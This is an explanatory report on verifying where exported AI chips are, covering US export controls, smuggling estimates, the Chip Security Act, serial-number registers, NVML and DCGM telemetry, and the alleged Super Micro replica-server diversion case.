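# Locating deployed AI chips with serial numbers, NVML and DCGM telemetry, and reply-time measurement

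## Why AI chips are hard to trace and what a location check must show

AI chips are the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces these controls, and it authorises exports to particular destinations and users. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow.

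Smugglers have diverted large numbers of chips, so lawmakers and chip makers have taken up location verification, which means checking where a chip is after it has been sold. Some of the tools for this already exist. Nvidia's data-centre chips, which the company calls GPUs, carry serial numbers that Nvidia's software can read. Each GPU sits in a host, a server with its own processor and operating system. Software on the host reads the GPU's identity and state through a programming interface called NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library. DCGM, the NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager, collects health and performance data from many GPUs at once. Such data are called telemetry, meaning measurements that a machine reports about itself, such as temperature, power, errors and use. Engineers built these tools to keep data centres running, but in export enforcement, the person who runs the host may want them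 to report false information.

### From the designer to the data centre

In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. First, American companies design most of the AI chips that go abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so US officers have few chances to notice or stop a diverted shipment. Second, the designer often does not sell directly to the user. A chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

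Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe Nvidia's sales channels in more detail in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through a chain of distributors and resellers. There are only a handful of large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely deal with end customers and instead sell to a great many resellers around the world, most of them small.

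Nvidia's sales records cover only its direct buyers. Any resale is recorded in another company's books, often in another country, and US law gives Nvidia only a limited duty to look further. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They may not deliberately avoid that knowledge, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable under the same US rules, but inspecting their records or premises usually requires a foreign government's help.

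Licence applications and export filings at BIS list quantities and end users, but they record cumulative shipments and do not show which chips are in a given building today. One class of customer, Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rule does not require such logs.

A sales record can correctly name the buyer of a chip without showing who controls it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, discusses the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that news reports describe as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Kondi found a network of ultimate owners behind the company who may have ties to China.

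### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, only estimates. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The two central figures differ partly because the first counts chips, while the second measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 GPU, so one newer chip can count as several. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the computing power in China.

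Epoch's range is wide because it includes an estimate of undetected smuggling. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is about where the range begins, and everything above that is inferred. Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is under water. If 50% of the trade is undetected, Epoch's documented figure would imply a total of about 600,000, while 90% would imply about 3 million, well above Epoch's upper limit.

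Earlier estimates were even less precise. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), a release from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Some of the evidence in the paper itself, CNAS (2025), came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. If the sellers' claims are true, they had around 100,000 H100s in stock. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

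Little of the traffic leaves a clear trace in trade records. Kondi could identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is over two hundred times the value of the shipments Kondi identified, but it is only a hint of untraced traffic, because mismatched customs figures can have innocent causes.

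BIS catches smugglers with its existing sources, which Tavenner's interview lists as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and checks on end users overseas. Unlike these sources, a location check would produce a list of individual chips whose whereabouts nobody can confirm.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We know where this chip is" sounds like one statement. It contains four, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another:

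- Identity: the evidence concerns this particular chip and no other.
- Freshness: the chip itself answered now, at the time of the check.
- Location: the chip was in a certain place, or within a certain area, when it answered.
- Integrity: nobody altered the evidence on its way to the person who relies on it.

The location claim is in the past tense because a check shows only where a server was when it replied. A server that replied from its proper rack on Monday can be moved on Tuesday without making Monday's result false.

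Suppose a data-centre operator sends BIS a spreadsheet listing the serial number and rack of every GPU it bought. The serial numbers name the chips in question, but they support the identity claim only weakly because anyone can type a number into a cell or print it on a label. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which three men affiliated with Super Micro were indicted for an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. An inspector comparing those stickers with a spreadsheet could have found that they matched. The spreadsheet's only evidence for freshness, location and integrity is the operator's word.

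Software that reads the serial number from a working GPU is better than a sticker, but how much better depends on who controls the software. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen ask whether a method of location verification is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. These criteria apply roughly as follows to a GPU in a foreign data centre: the method is verifiable if someone other than the owner can confirm the result, accurate if the result is precise enough to settle the question at hand, secure if it holds up against an operator who is trying to cheat, and repeatable if the verifier can keep running it, which is necessary because the equipment can move.

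CSET assessed five kinds of method against these criteria: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and "ping-based" verification, in which trusted servers at known places time a chip's replies. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. This result counts against relying on NVML and DCGM alone, because software that lists GPUs and reports on them is closest to an inventory management tool. The same applies to a fleet-monitoring service of the kind Nvidia announced in December 2025. CSET is also cautious about the methods that passed. It expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise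 smugglers' costs, and it warns that the shortcomings have had too little attention.

### Which place, and whose chip

How accurate a location check must be depends on the question. An estimate good to a few hundred kilometres is often enough to tell whether a GPU licensed for Malaysia is now in China. It can't confirm that the GPU is still in the building named on the licence, because a chip moved across town to an unauthorised customer would pass. Supporters of timing-based checks present this coarseness as an advantage. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that such a system would reveal nothing about a customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". That protects privacy, but it also means that site-level questions need other evidence, such as an inspection.

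Neither level of precision shows who is using the chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The piece argues from this that location tracking should be dropped, which seems too broad a conclusion. Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as separate matters with separate checks, and a location check can establish the first without establishing the other two.

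Existing proposals are much better at confirming where a cooperative owner's chip is than at finding a chip that someone has hidden. A timing check works only if the GPU is switched on, connected and running software that answers, and a smuggler can refuse to meet any of these conditions. The check therefore works by elimination. Honest owners' chips answer and drop off the list, and the chips that remain deserve a closer look. Some of those will be in a warehouse or on a ship, where timing checks reveal little, as Avellar and Grunewald note. BIS can use a missing answer to identify which chip to ask about and which buyer to call, but not to learn where the chip went.

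### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on a law that would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a House version six days later. The House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, required the Secretary of Commerce to mandate, within 180 days of enactment, location verification on every covered chip before export. It also required licence holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on the licence application, had gone to another user, or had been tampered with.

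The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The revision extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to require ten more staff at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him they were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

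In June 2026 Huizenga offered the Act as an addition to the annual defence bill. The text, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets this timetable:

| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Starts to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed regulations |
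| One year | Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for covered exports |
| Two years | Reports on possible improvements, then again each year for three years |
| Up to two years after an assessment | May require the improved mechanisms |

The June text leaves the choice of mechanism open. On-site audits and ping-based verification through a trusted server would both qualify. A US-headquartered company could also periodically state that all its chips are accounted for, if it shows continuous and secure control of them. Another entity could make the same statement if Commerce finds it reliable. The bill calls these statements "attestations", but they are different from cryptographic attestations, which the chip itself signs. Commerce may, but need not, keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch,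 a geofence or a physical change to the hardware. Any technical solution under such a rule would probably have to run on chips as Nvidia and its competitors now build them.

The required check has also become easier. The 2025 bill covered any departure from the location on the application, which called for site-level evidence. Huizenga's amendment calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to "destinations of concern", and country-level evidence can often establish that. The amendment is stricter in another respect, because the final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted to such a destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under such a rule, companies would have to report a chip that remained unresponsive even if nobody had evidence of smuggling.

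The Chip Security Act was added to the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three chip-export measures, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, names the Chip Security Act as one of the three. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 9 December, when the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according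 to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). The Act's wording may have changed since June, but if the bill passes in December with the June deadlines intact, exporters will have to comply by December 2027.

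## Building a register of chips from their serial numbers

A chip register is a database that links each chip's identifiers to its owner, authorised site and history. A location check needs one because finding a GPU in Kuala Lumpur doesn't show whether it is authorised to be there. The first difficulty is choosing which identifiers to record, because a server with eight GPUs carries dozens of numbers. Some identify a circuit board or a whole server, and others identify only a slot.

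### What each number belongs to

The maker puts a serial number on a tag on the GPU's board. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries* reference, the NVML call `nvmlDeviceGetSerial` reads the same number from a working GPU and returns it as a string of up to 29 letters and digits. The call works on all products with an InfoROM, a small flash memory on the board. The number belongs to the board or module, so two GPUs on one board would share it. Separate NVML calls show whether a board carries several GPUs and whether two GPUs are on the same board.

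Another call, `nvmlDeviceGetUUID`, works on all products and returns a universally unique identifier (UUID), a hexadecimal string in five parts. The UUID identifies the individual GPU but, unlike the serial number, doesn't match anything printed on the board, so nobody can compare a log that holds only UUIDs with a photograph of the labels. A register therefore needs both numbers, read from the same board. It also has to allow for MIG, a feature that splits one GPU into several smaller virtual ones. Each virtual GPU gets its own UUID, so a register that treated every UUID as a chip would count the same GPU several times.

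Some other identifiers aren't useful for a register. Arch Linux's copy of the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, recommends selecting a GPU by its UUID or PCI bus ID. The bus ID helps an administrator find a GPU in a server, but it identifies a position, so a replacement GPU in the same slot will normally have the same one. NVML's "board ID" is only a number counted up from zero. Administrators can set a hostname on Blackwell and newer GPUs, but it disappears when the GPU resets.

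The server builder gives the whole machine a serial number. The agent for Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service, also lists a system UUID and a machine ID for the host, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. The UUID usually comes from the motherboard's firmware and the machine ID from the operating system, so replacing the motherboard can change the UUID and reinstalling the operating system can change the machine ID, even if all eight GPUs stay in place.

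Advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets a verifier confirm a chip's identity rather than rely on a reported serial number. A register should list the matching public key or certificate beside each serial number.

| Identifier | What it belongs to | How to read it | Matches the tag on the GPU board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Board or module | By eye | It is the tag |
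| Board serial number | Board or module | `nvmlDeviceGetSerial`, on products with an InfoROM | Yes |
| GPU UUID | Individual GPU | `nvmlDeviceGetUUID`, on all products | No |
| Server serial number | Whole server | Server label or the builder's software | No |
| Key-based identity | The silicon | Signed reply from the chip; `nvmlDeviceGetConfComputeGpuCertificate` retrieves the certificate details | No |

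NVIDIA calls the serial number and UUID in a GPU immutable, but a register receives copies that have passed through the host's software, which the operator controls. NVML can verify the InfoROM's checksums, which can reveal corrupted data but, unlike a signature, can't show who wrote it.

### From the factory to the rack

The maker is best placed to open a chip's record because it can read every identifier at once when it switches the board on for testing. The record should contain the board serial number, the UUID, the part number (which shows the model) and the public key. If the maker doesn't record which UUID goes with which serial number, everyone later in the chain has to rely on a pairing reported by a host that somebody else controls.

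Each seller then has to add the buyer, the date, the export authorisation and the delivery address. Much of this information already appears in the documents that accompany an export. Avellar and Grunewald's list of these includes the licence, the purchase order, the commercial invoice, the end-use statement and the air waybill or bill of lading. The exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave, and the system issues a transaction number as proof of filing. If the seller entered that number beside the serial numbers, a filing for 400 eight-GPU servers would be linked to 3,200 particular GPUs. The buyer's receiving report could then confirm that those GPUs arrived.

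Avellar and Grunewald would check such papers for a random sample of chips, since they think it infeasible to follow every chip through every reseller. Even then, they rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide their owners. Paper checks therefore work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. A register would divide the work among sellers, each recording its own sales as they happen, with the invoice at hand. A dishonest reseller could still record a sale to a respectable-looking shell company. But if sellers report honestly, BIS could at least see which GPUs went to a distributor two years ago and have no recorded buyer since.

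A server with eight GPUs needs nine linked records, one for the machine and one for each GPU. The server builder should create the links because it is the first company to know both sets of numbers. The machine's record holds its serial number, model and system UUID. Each GPU's record also includes its slot, which NVML can help determine with a call that identifies each GPU module on the baseboard, the large circuit board that carries the GPUs. When the server changes hands, all nine records move together. If the register held only the server's serial number, an owner could sell the eight GPUs separately and the record of the empty chassis would still look correct.

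### Repairs, replacements and resales

Even at an honest site, the installed GPUs gradually stop matching the original list as failed ones are removed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on this, from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,056 GPUs (448 A100s and 608 H100s). Four A100s had to be removed within 895 days because they failed to boot, and two H100s within 146 days because of memory errors that the GPUs' own repair mechanism couldn't fix.

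Avellar and Grunewald put the replacement rate at about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000 GPUs. The figure follows from the time that the GPUs spent in service:

(448 × 895 + 608 × 146) ÷ 365 ≈ 1,342 GPU-years

6 ÷ 1,342 ≈ 0.45% a year

Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. If they happened independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.16% to 1% a year. The rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, but the H100 figure is based on just two modules. Average utilization on Delta was also only 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and more heavily used GPUs may fail more often.

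At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace 45 a year. If nobody updated the register for three years, about 135 of its serial numbers would be missing from the site and about 135 unfamiliar ones would have appeared. An investigator would struggle to distinguish a diverted batch of a hundred GPUs from these routine replacements.

Replacing a module requires two entries in the register. The technician records the new module's serial number and UUID for the slot. The old module stays in the register, with the repair depot, the maker or a scrap dealer as its location, until somebody other than the operator confirms receiving it. This confirmation matters because the easiest way to explain a missing chip is to say it broke. If the maker refurbishes the module and sends it to another customer, the same record continues with a new owner and site.

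Resales work in much the same way, except that the seller should check that the export authorisation covers the new owner and location before the record changes. Retirement is easier to overlook. NVIDIA tells operators to unenrol its agent when they decommission a machine, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops its reports. A scrapped server then looks the same to the vendor as one that somebody has unplugged and shipped abroad, so the owner has to record separately what happened to the GPUs.

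### Reconciling a shipment with a site's report

Suppose an exporter ships four servers with 32 GPUs to a licensed data centre in Malaysia. Six months later the operator sends in a report of the GPUs on site, which also has 32 rows. Comparing the two lists gives this result:

| Comparison | Number |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers on the shipment list | 32 |
| Rows in the site's report | 32 |
| Shipped serial numbers that appear in the report | 29 |
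| Shipped serial numbers missing from the report | 3 |
| Rows that repeat a serial number already reported | 1 |
| Rows with a serial number not on the shipment list | 2 |

Anybody who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

The three missing GPUs may be in a storeroom, switched off, under repair or in another country. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were unavailable 0.6% to 0.7% of the time, and that a single recovery could take most of a day. Because of such temporary faults, one reading of a large site will nearly always miss a few GPUs. But when a server is down, all eight of its GPUs are missing from the reading, so three GPUs missing from three different servers suggest that something happened to individual modules.

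The investigator should search the whole register for the two unknown numbers, not just this shipment. If the maker issued a number and another customer owns the GPU, somebody has sold or lent it without recording it, or a repair depot has supplied it as a spare. If the maker never issued the number, somebody mistyped it or made it up.

The UUID can help explain why a serial number appears twice. Two rows with the same serial number and UUID describe one GPU that the operator listed twice, perhaps because a technician moved it between servers while somebody was compiling the report. If the UUIDs differ, the two GPUs may share a board, or somebody may have copied the serial number. The same serial number could also appear at two sites, which only a register covering both would reveal.

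Suppose the operator explains the two unknown numbers. One belongs to a replacement module, and the maker confirms that it has received the broken module, whose number was on the missing list. The other differs by one character from a missing number, and a fresh NVML reading gives the correct version. That leaves one missing GPU and one repeated row, which is listed in the slot where the missing GPU should be. A clerk may have pasted the row twice by mistake, or someone may have repeated it to hide the GPU's absence, and the spreadsheet would look the same in both cases. If an NVML reading from that slot returned the missing number, it would support the innocent explanation. A reply signed with the chip's key would be stronger evidence.

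The investigator can use the replacement rate to judge such explanations. At 0.45% a year, a group of 32 GPUs would need about one replacement every seven years, so needing one within six months is only mildly unlucky. If the operator had blamed breakdowns for all three missing GPUs, the investigator would have good reason to doubt that explanation, unless the modules shared a defect.

### Dummy servers with real-looking labels

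The example assumes that the numbers in the report came from GPUs. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that many came from stickers.

According to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert*, which the Department of Justice released to the press in March 2026, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly posed as the end user while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The release doesn't name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies one of the three accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, as a co-founder of Supermicro. The others are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

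The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants and their partners deceived the staff by staging thousands of non-working replica servers. Some of the replicas were reused for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker working on the replicas. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection.

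Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Stickers with genuine serial numbers would have matched a better register too, so it would not have exposed the dummies by itself. Inspectors need to switch on a random sample of servers and read the serial numbers from the GPUs inside, which a non-working replica cannot supply. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend screening quickly by serial number, then confirming with a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip.

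A register that recorded when each server first went into service could also have raised suspicion. The buyer was supposedly keeping its servers in rented warehouses. Companies don't usually leave expensive hardware uninstalled while it loses value every month, so a large stock of servers that had never gone into service would have been a reason to inspect the buyer early.

### Who should keep the register

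Current US rules produce parts of a register but don't require anyone to assemble one. Chip fabricators must report quarterly to BIS on some of the designers they work for, and BIS receives licence applications and export filings when chips are exported. Records are sparser after the chips arrive, because the general record-keeping rule, 15 C.F.R. § 762.2(a), doesn't require the inventory logs that Data Center Validated End Users must keep. BIS could require other buyers to keep these logs too, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. It already has the authority to review export and shipping documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

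Nvidia could keep the register at the lowest cost, since it assigns the serial numbers and handles many of the repairs. But it knows only its direct buyers, and its resellers might not want to show it their customer lists. It would also be policing sales that it earns money from. Staff can be a risk too. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. If the people who sell the chips can also edit the register, the same person may forge both the sales documents and the register entry.

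Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS can make reporting a condition of export, already sees the export filings, and could compare chips from Nvidia with those from AMD and other makers. But a small budget and outdated technology limit the agency's capacity, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve the problem.

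Accredited private auditors could take over some of the work, and they would have less of a financial stake in the sale than the maker does, but no accreditation system exists yet. Export filings are confidential, so BIS would also have to give the auditors access to them. If each audit firm kept its own register, none could spot a serial number that appeared at two sites with different auditors.

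It seems best for makers to confirm which serial numbers, UUIDs and keys belong together, for BIS to hold the records of owners and sites, and for auditors to check samples of those records against the hardware. No seller could then change a chip's owner or location without leaving a record at BIS. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would permit such a register but not require one.

Resales between foreign companies would remain the weakest part under any of these arrangements. Avellar and Grunewald want the register to include re-exports from third countries, but they accept that some resellers and governments may not cooperate. Where they don't, the register would show the last owner who reported, and BIS could not tell from the entry whether that company still had the chip.

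## Reading chip data with NVML and DCGM

A chip register shows where GPUs are supposed to be, and someone has to compare it with the GPUs actually installed. Many sites with NVIDIA hardware already run software that could supply the data for this comparison. NVIDIA distributes NVML with the GPU driver, and operators who want closer monitoring also install DCGM on each server. They use the two to find GPUs that are overheating, failing or idle.

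### From a sensor to a dashboard

Suppose a GPU is drawing 271.4 watts, the figure that NVIDIA's *Core Services* uses as an example. The reading reaches the operator's screen in five steps:

1. Sensors measure the power, and the GPU's firmware, the low-level software that runs on the GPU itself, makes the measurement available to the host.
2. The driver, the software through which the host's operating system controls the GPU, collects it.
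3. NVML returns it to any program that makes the call `nvmlDeviceGetPowerUsage`. NVML counts in milliwatts, so the program receives the number 271,400.
4. DCGM's host engine, a program that runs continuously on the server, stores the value in watts with a time and a status.
5. DCGM Exporter publishes the stored value for a monitoring system such as Prometheus, which might collect it once a minute and pass it to a dashboard.

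NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the same order for Fleet Intelligence, except that the service's agent takes the exporter's place at the end.

According to NVIDIA, NVML's power call returns an instantaneous value on GPUs built around the GA100 chip, such as the A100, and on older ones, but a one-second average on newer GPUs such as the H100. A very short power spike could therefore show up on an A100 but be averaged out on an H100.

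Most NVML calls return one kind of information about one GPU, while DCGM can collect the same information repeatedly from many GPUs. An administrator can put GPUs into a group, for example all those assigned to one job, and set a "watch" on it, which is a standing request to collect certain readings at a certain interval and keep them for a certain time. If the watch samples power every second and keeps ten minutes of data, the host engine holds 600 samples for each GPU. DCGM also has modules that check a GPU's health, run diagnostic tests and summarise the energy use and errors of a single job.

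DCGM keeps only a short history, however. NVIDIA describes the stored samples as "an operational cache, not a durable monitoring database", and restarting the host engine erases them. An investigator who wants to know what a GPU was doing months ago therefore depends on what the operator saved elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *Learn*, a program that asks DCGM for a reading normally gets the latest stored sample and doesn't trigger a new measurement. The program needs the sample's timestamp to tell whether the value is one second or several minutes old.

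Operators normally use both tools inside the data centre. NVML returns data to programs on the same host, and NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* describes DCGM's groups as collections of GPUs "on the local node", meaning one server. DCGM host engines don't share groups or samples with each other, so the operator's monitoring system must combine data from across the site. NVIDIA receives these readings only if the operator sends them, for instance by enrolling in Fleet Intelligence.

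### What the readings reveal about a chip's use

DCGM gives each reading a field number. The table lists the fields most useful for judging how someone is using a GPU. The field numbers and most of the units come from NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*.

| Reading | DCGM field | Unit | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 155 | Watts | Whether the GPU is idle or working hard |
| Energy | 156 | Millijoules since the driver last loaded | How much the GPU has been used; a drop to zero marks a restart |
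| Temperature | 150 (GPU), 140 (memory) | Degrees Celsius | How heavy the workload is and how good the cooling is |
| Clock speed | 100 (processor), 101 (memory) | Megahertz | Whether heat or a power limit is slowing the GPU |
| Utilisation | 203, 1002, 1004 | Share of time or of clock cycles | Whether programs are running and which circuits they use |
| Memory errors | 310 to 313 | Count | Faults that could explain a later replacement |
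| Interconnect traffic | 1011 (sent), 1012 (received) | Bytes | Whether GPUs are working together on one job |
| Interconnect state | 1508 | Status code | Whether a link between GPUs is working |
| Software versions | 1 (driver), 85 (firmware) | Text | Whether the software is current and matches the rest of the fleet |

Utilisation is easy to misread because DCGM measures it in several ways. Field 203, the familiar "GPU utilisation" figure, shows roughly how much of the time the GPU was running anything at all. Field 1002 gives the share of clock cycles in which the GPU's processing units had work assigned. Field 1004 covers only the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in AI models. A GPU running a badly written program all day could score close to 100% on field 203 and almost zero on field 1004.

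Several fields together can suggest what kind of job is running. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute puts a GPU in an input-and-output category when its memory-copy utilisation reaches 40%. An export investigator might try something similar to distinguish AI training from running a chatbot. A large training run tends to keep many GPUs at high power for days or weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while demand for a chatbot usually rises and falls over its users' day. These are only tendencies, and an operator could run both kinds of job on the same GPUs.

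The readings are much less useful for identifying the user. NVML can list the programs running on a GPU and how much memory each one uses, but for AI work the program's name is often just "python", the programming language. NVML also can't currently report how much each program uses the processor on GPUs that MIG has split into several virtual ones.

Anyone who collects readings from several sites also has to check field names and units. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the cluster-setup toolkit Omnia, gives the energy field in joules, whereas Nvidia's catalogue gives it in millijoules. Confusing the two would produce a thousandfold error. Omnia and the Kempner Institute also use a different name for the power field than Nvidia's current catalogue does.

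Missing values are common, and most have innocent explanations. The GPU may be too old to support a field, the program may lack permission to read it, or the GPU may have "fallen off the bus", Nvidia's phrase for a GPU that the host can no longer reach. If DCGM stops, the Fleet Intelligence agent loses many of its GPU readings but can still report on the rest of the server.

### No field for location

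Neither NVML's device queries nor DCGM's field catalogue includes a geographic location. DCGM's fields range from the driver version to counters for individual links between GPUs, but none gives a country, coordinates or an internet address. NVIDIA's *Change Log* for NVML lists no location query among the additions between versions 535 and 615. A data-centre GPU has no satellite receiver to supply its location. The host's internet address can give a rough location, but it belongs to the network connection, not the GPU.

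The closest thing to a location in this data is a set of fields that describe a GPU's position in its equipment. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, NVML can return the chassis serial number, the slot and tray numbers, and the GPU's number within its server in NVIDIA's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t* structure. DCGM has matching fields, numbered 572 to 577. A technician can use them to find a broken GPU in a data hall.

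These fields are more useful alongside a register. Suppose the register lists a chassis at a data centre in Malaysia. If one of its GPUs later reports a different chassis number, somebody has probably moved the module, and the register should record a repair or sale that explains the move. But if somebody ships the whole chassis to another country, none of these numbers change.

An operator can also attach a place name to the data, for example by choosing "singapore-07" as a GPU's hostname or by entering a "compute zone" when enrolling a server in Fleet Intelligence. The operator supplies both, so they show only where the operator says the GPU is.

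Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, can print timestamped readings, and Dell's *PowerEdge* page on troubleshooting recommends such a command for power and clock speeds. With temperature and utilisation added, the command might return the following for two H100s. The values are invented, but the format is realistic.

```
Server in Singapore
timestamp, name, temperature.gpu, power.draw [W], clocks.current.sm [MHz], utilization.gpu [%]
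2026/12/01 14:00:00.112, NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3, 61, 671.35 W, 1755 MHz, 99 %

Server in Shenzhen
timestamp, name, temperature.gpu, power.draw [W], clocks.current.sm [MHz], utilization.gpu [%]
2026/12/01 14:00:00.118, NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3, 63, 668.92 W, 1770 MHz, 98 %
```

Without the headings, nobody could tell which line came from which city. The two-degree temperature difference could easily occur between neighbouring GPUs in one server, and the clocks match because Singapore and China share a time zone. The serial numbers would differ, but they would only identify the GPUs that replied. An investigator who looked them up in the register would learn only where those GPUs were supposed to be.

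### Why unsigned readings are weak evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the readings are genuine. An owner who has diverted a GPU has both a reason and the means to falsify them. Once the readings leave the firmware, they pass through software on the host, where the owner has administrator rights. The owner chooses which driver and monitoring software to install and can alter what they report. The owner also runs the network that carries the readings out of the building.

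The simplest option is to send nothing, since an administrator can stop these tools at any time. That is reasonable for monitoring software, but when no bad news arrives from a site, its owner may simply have stopped reporting.

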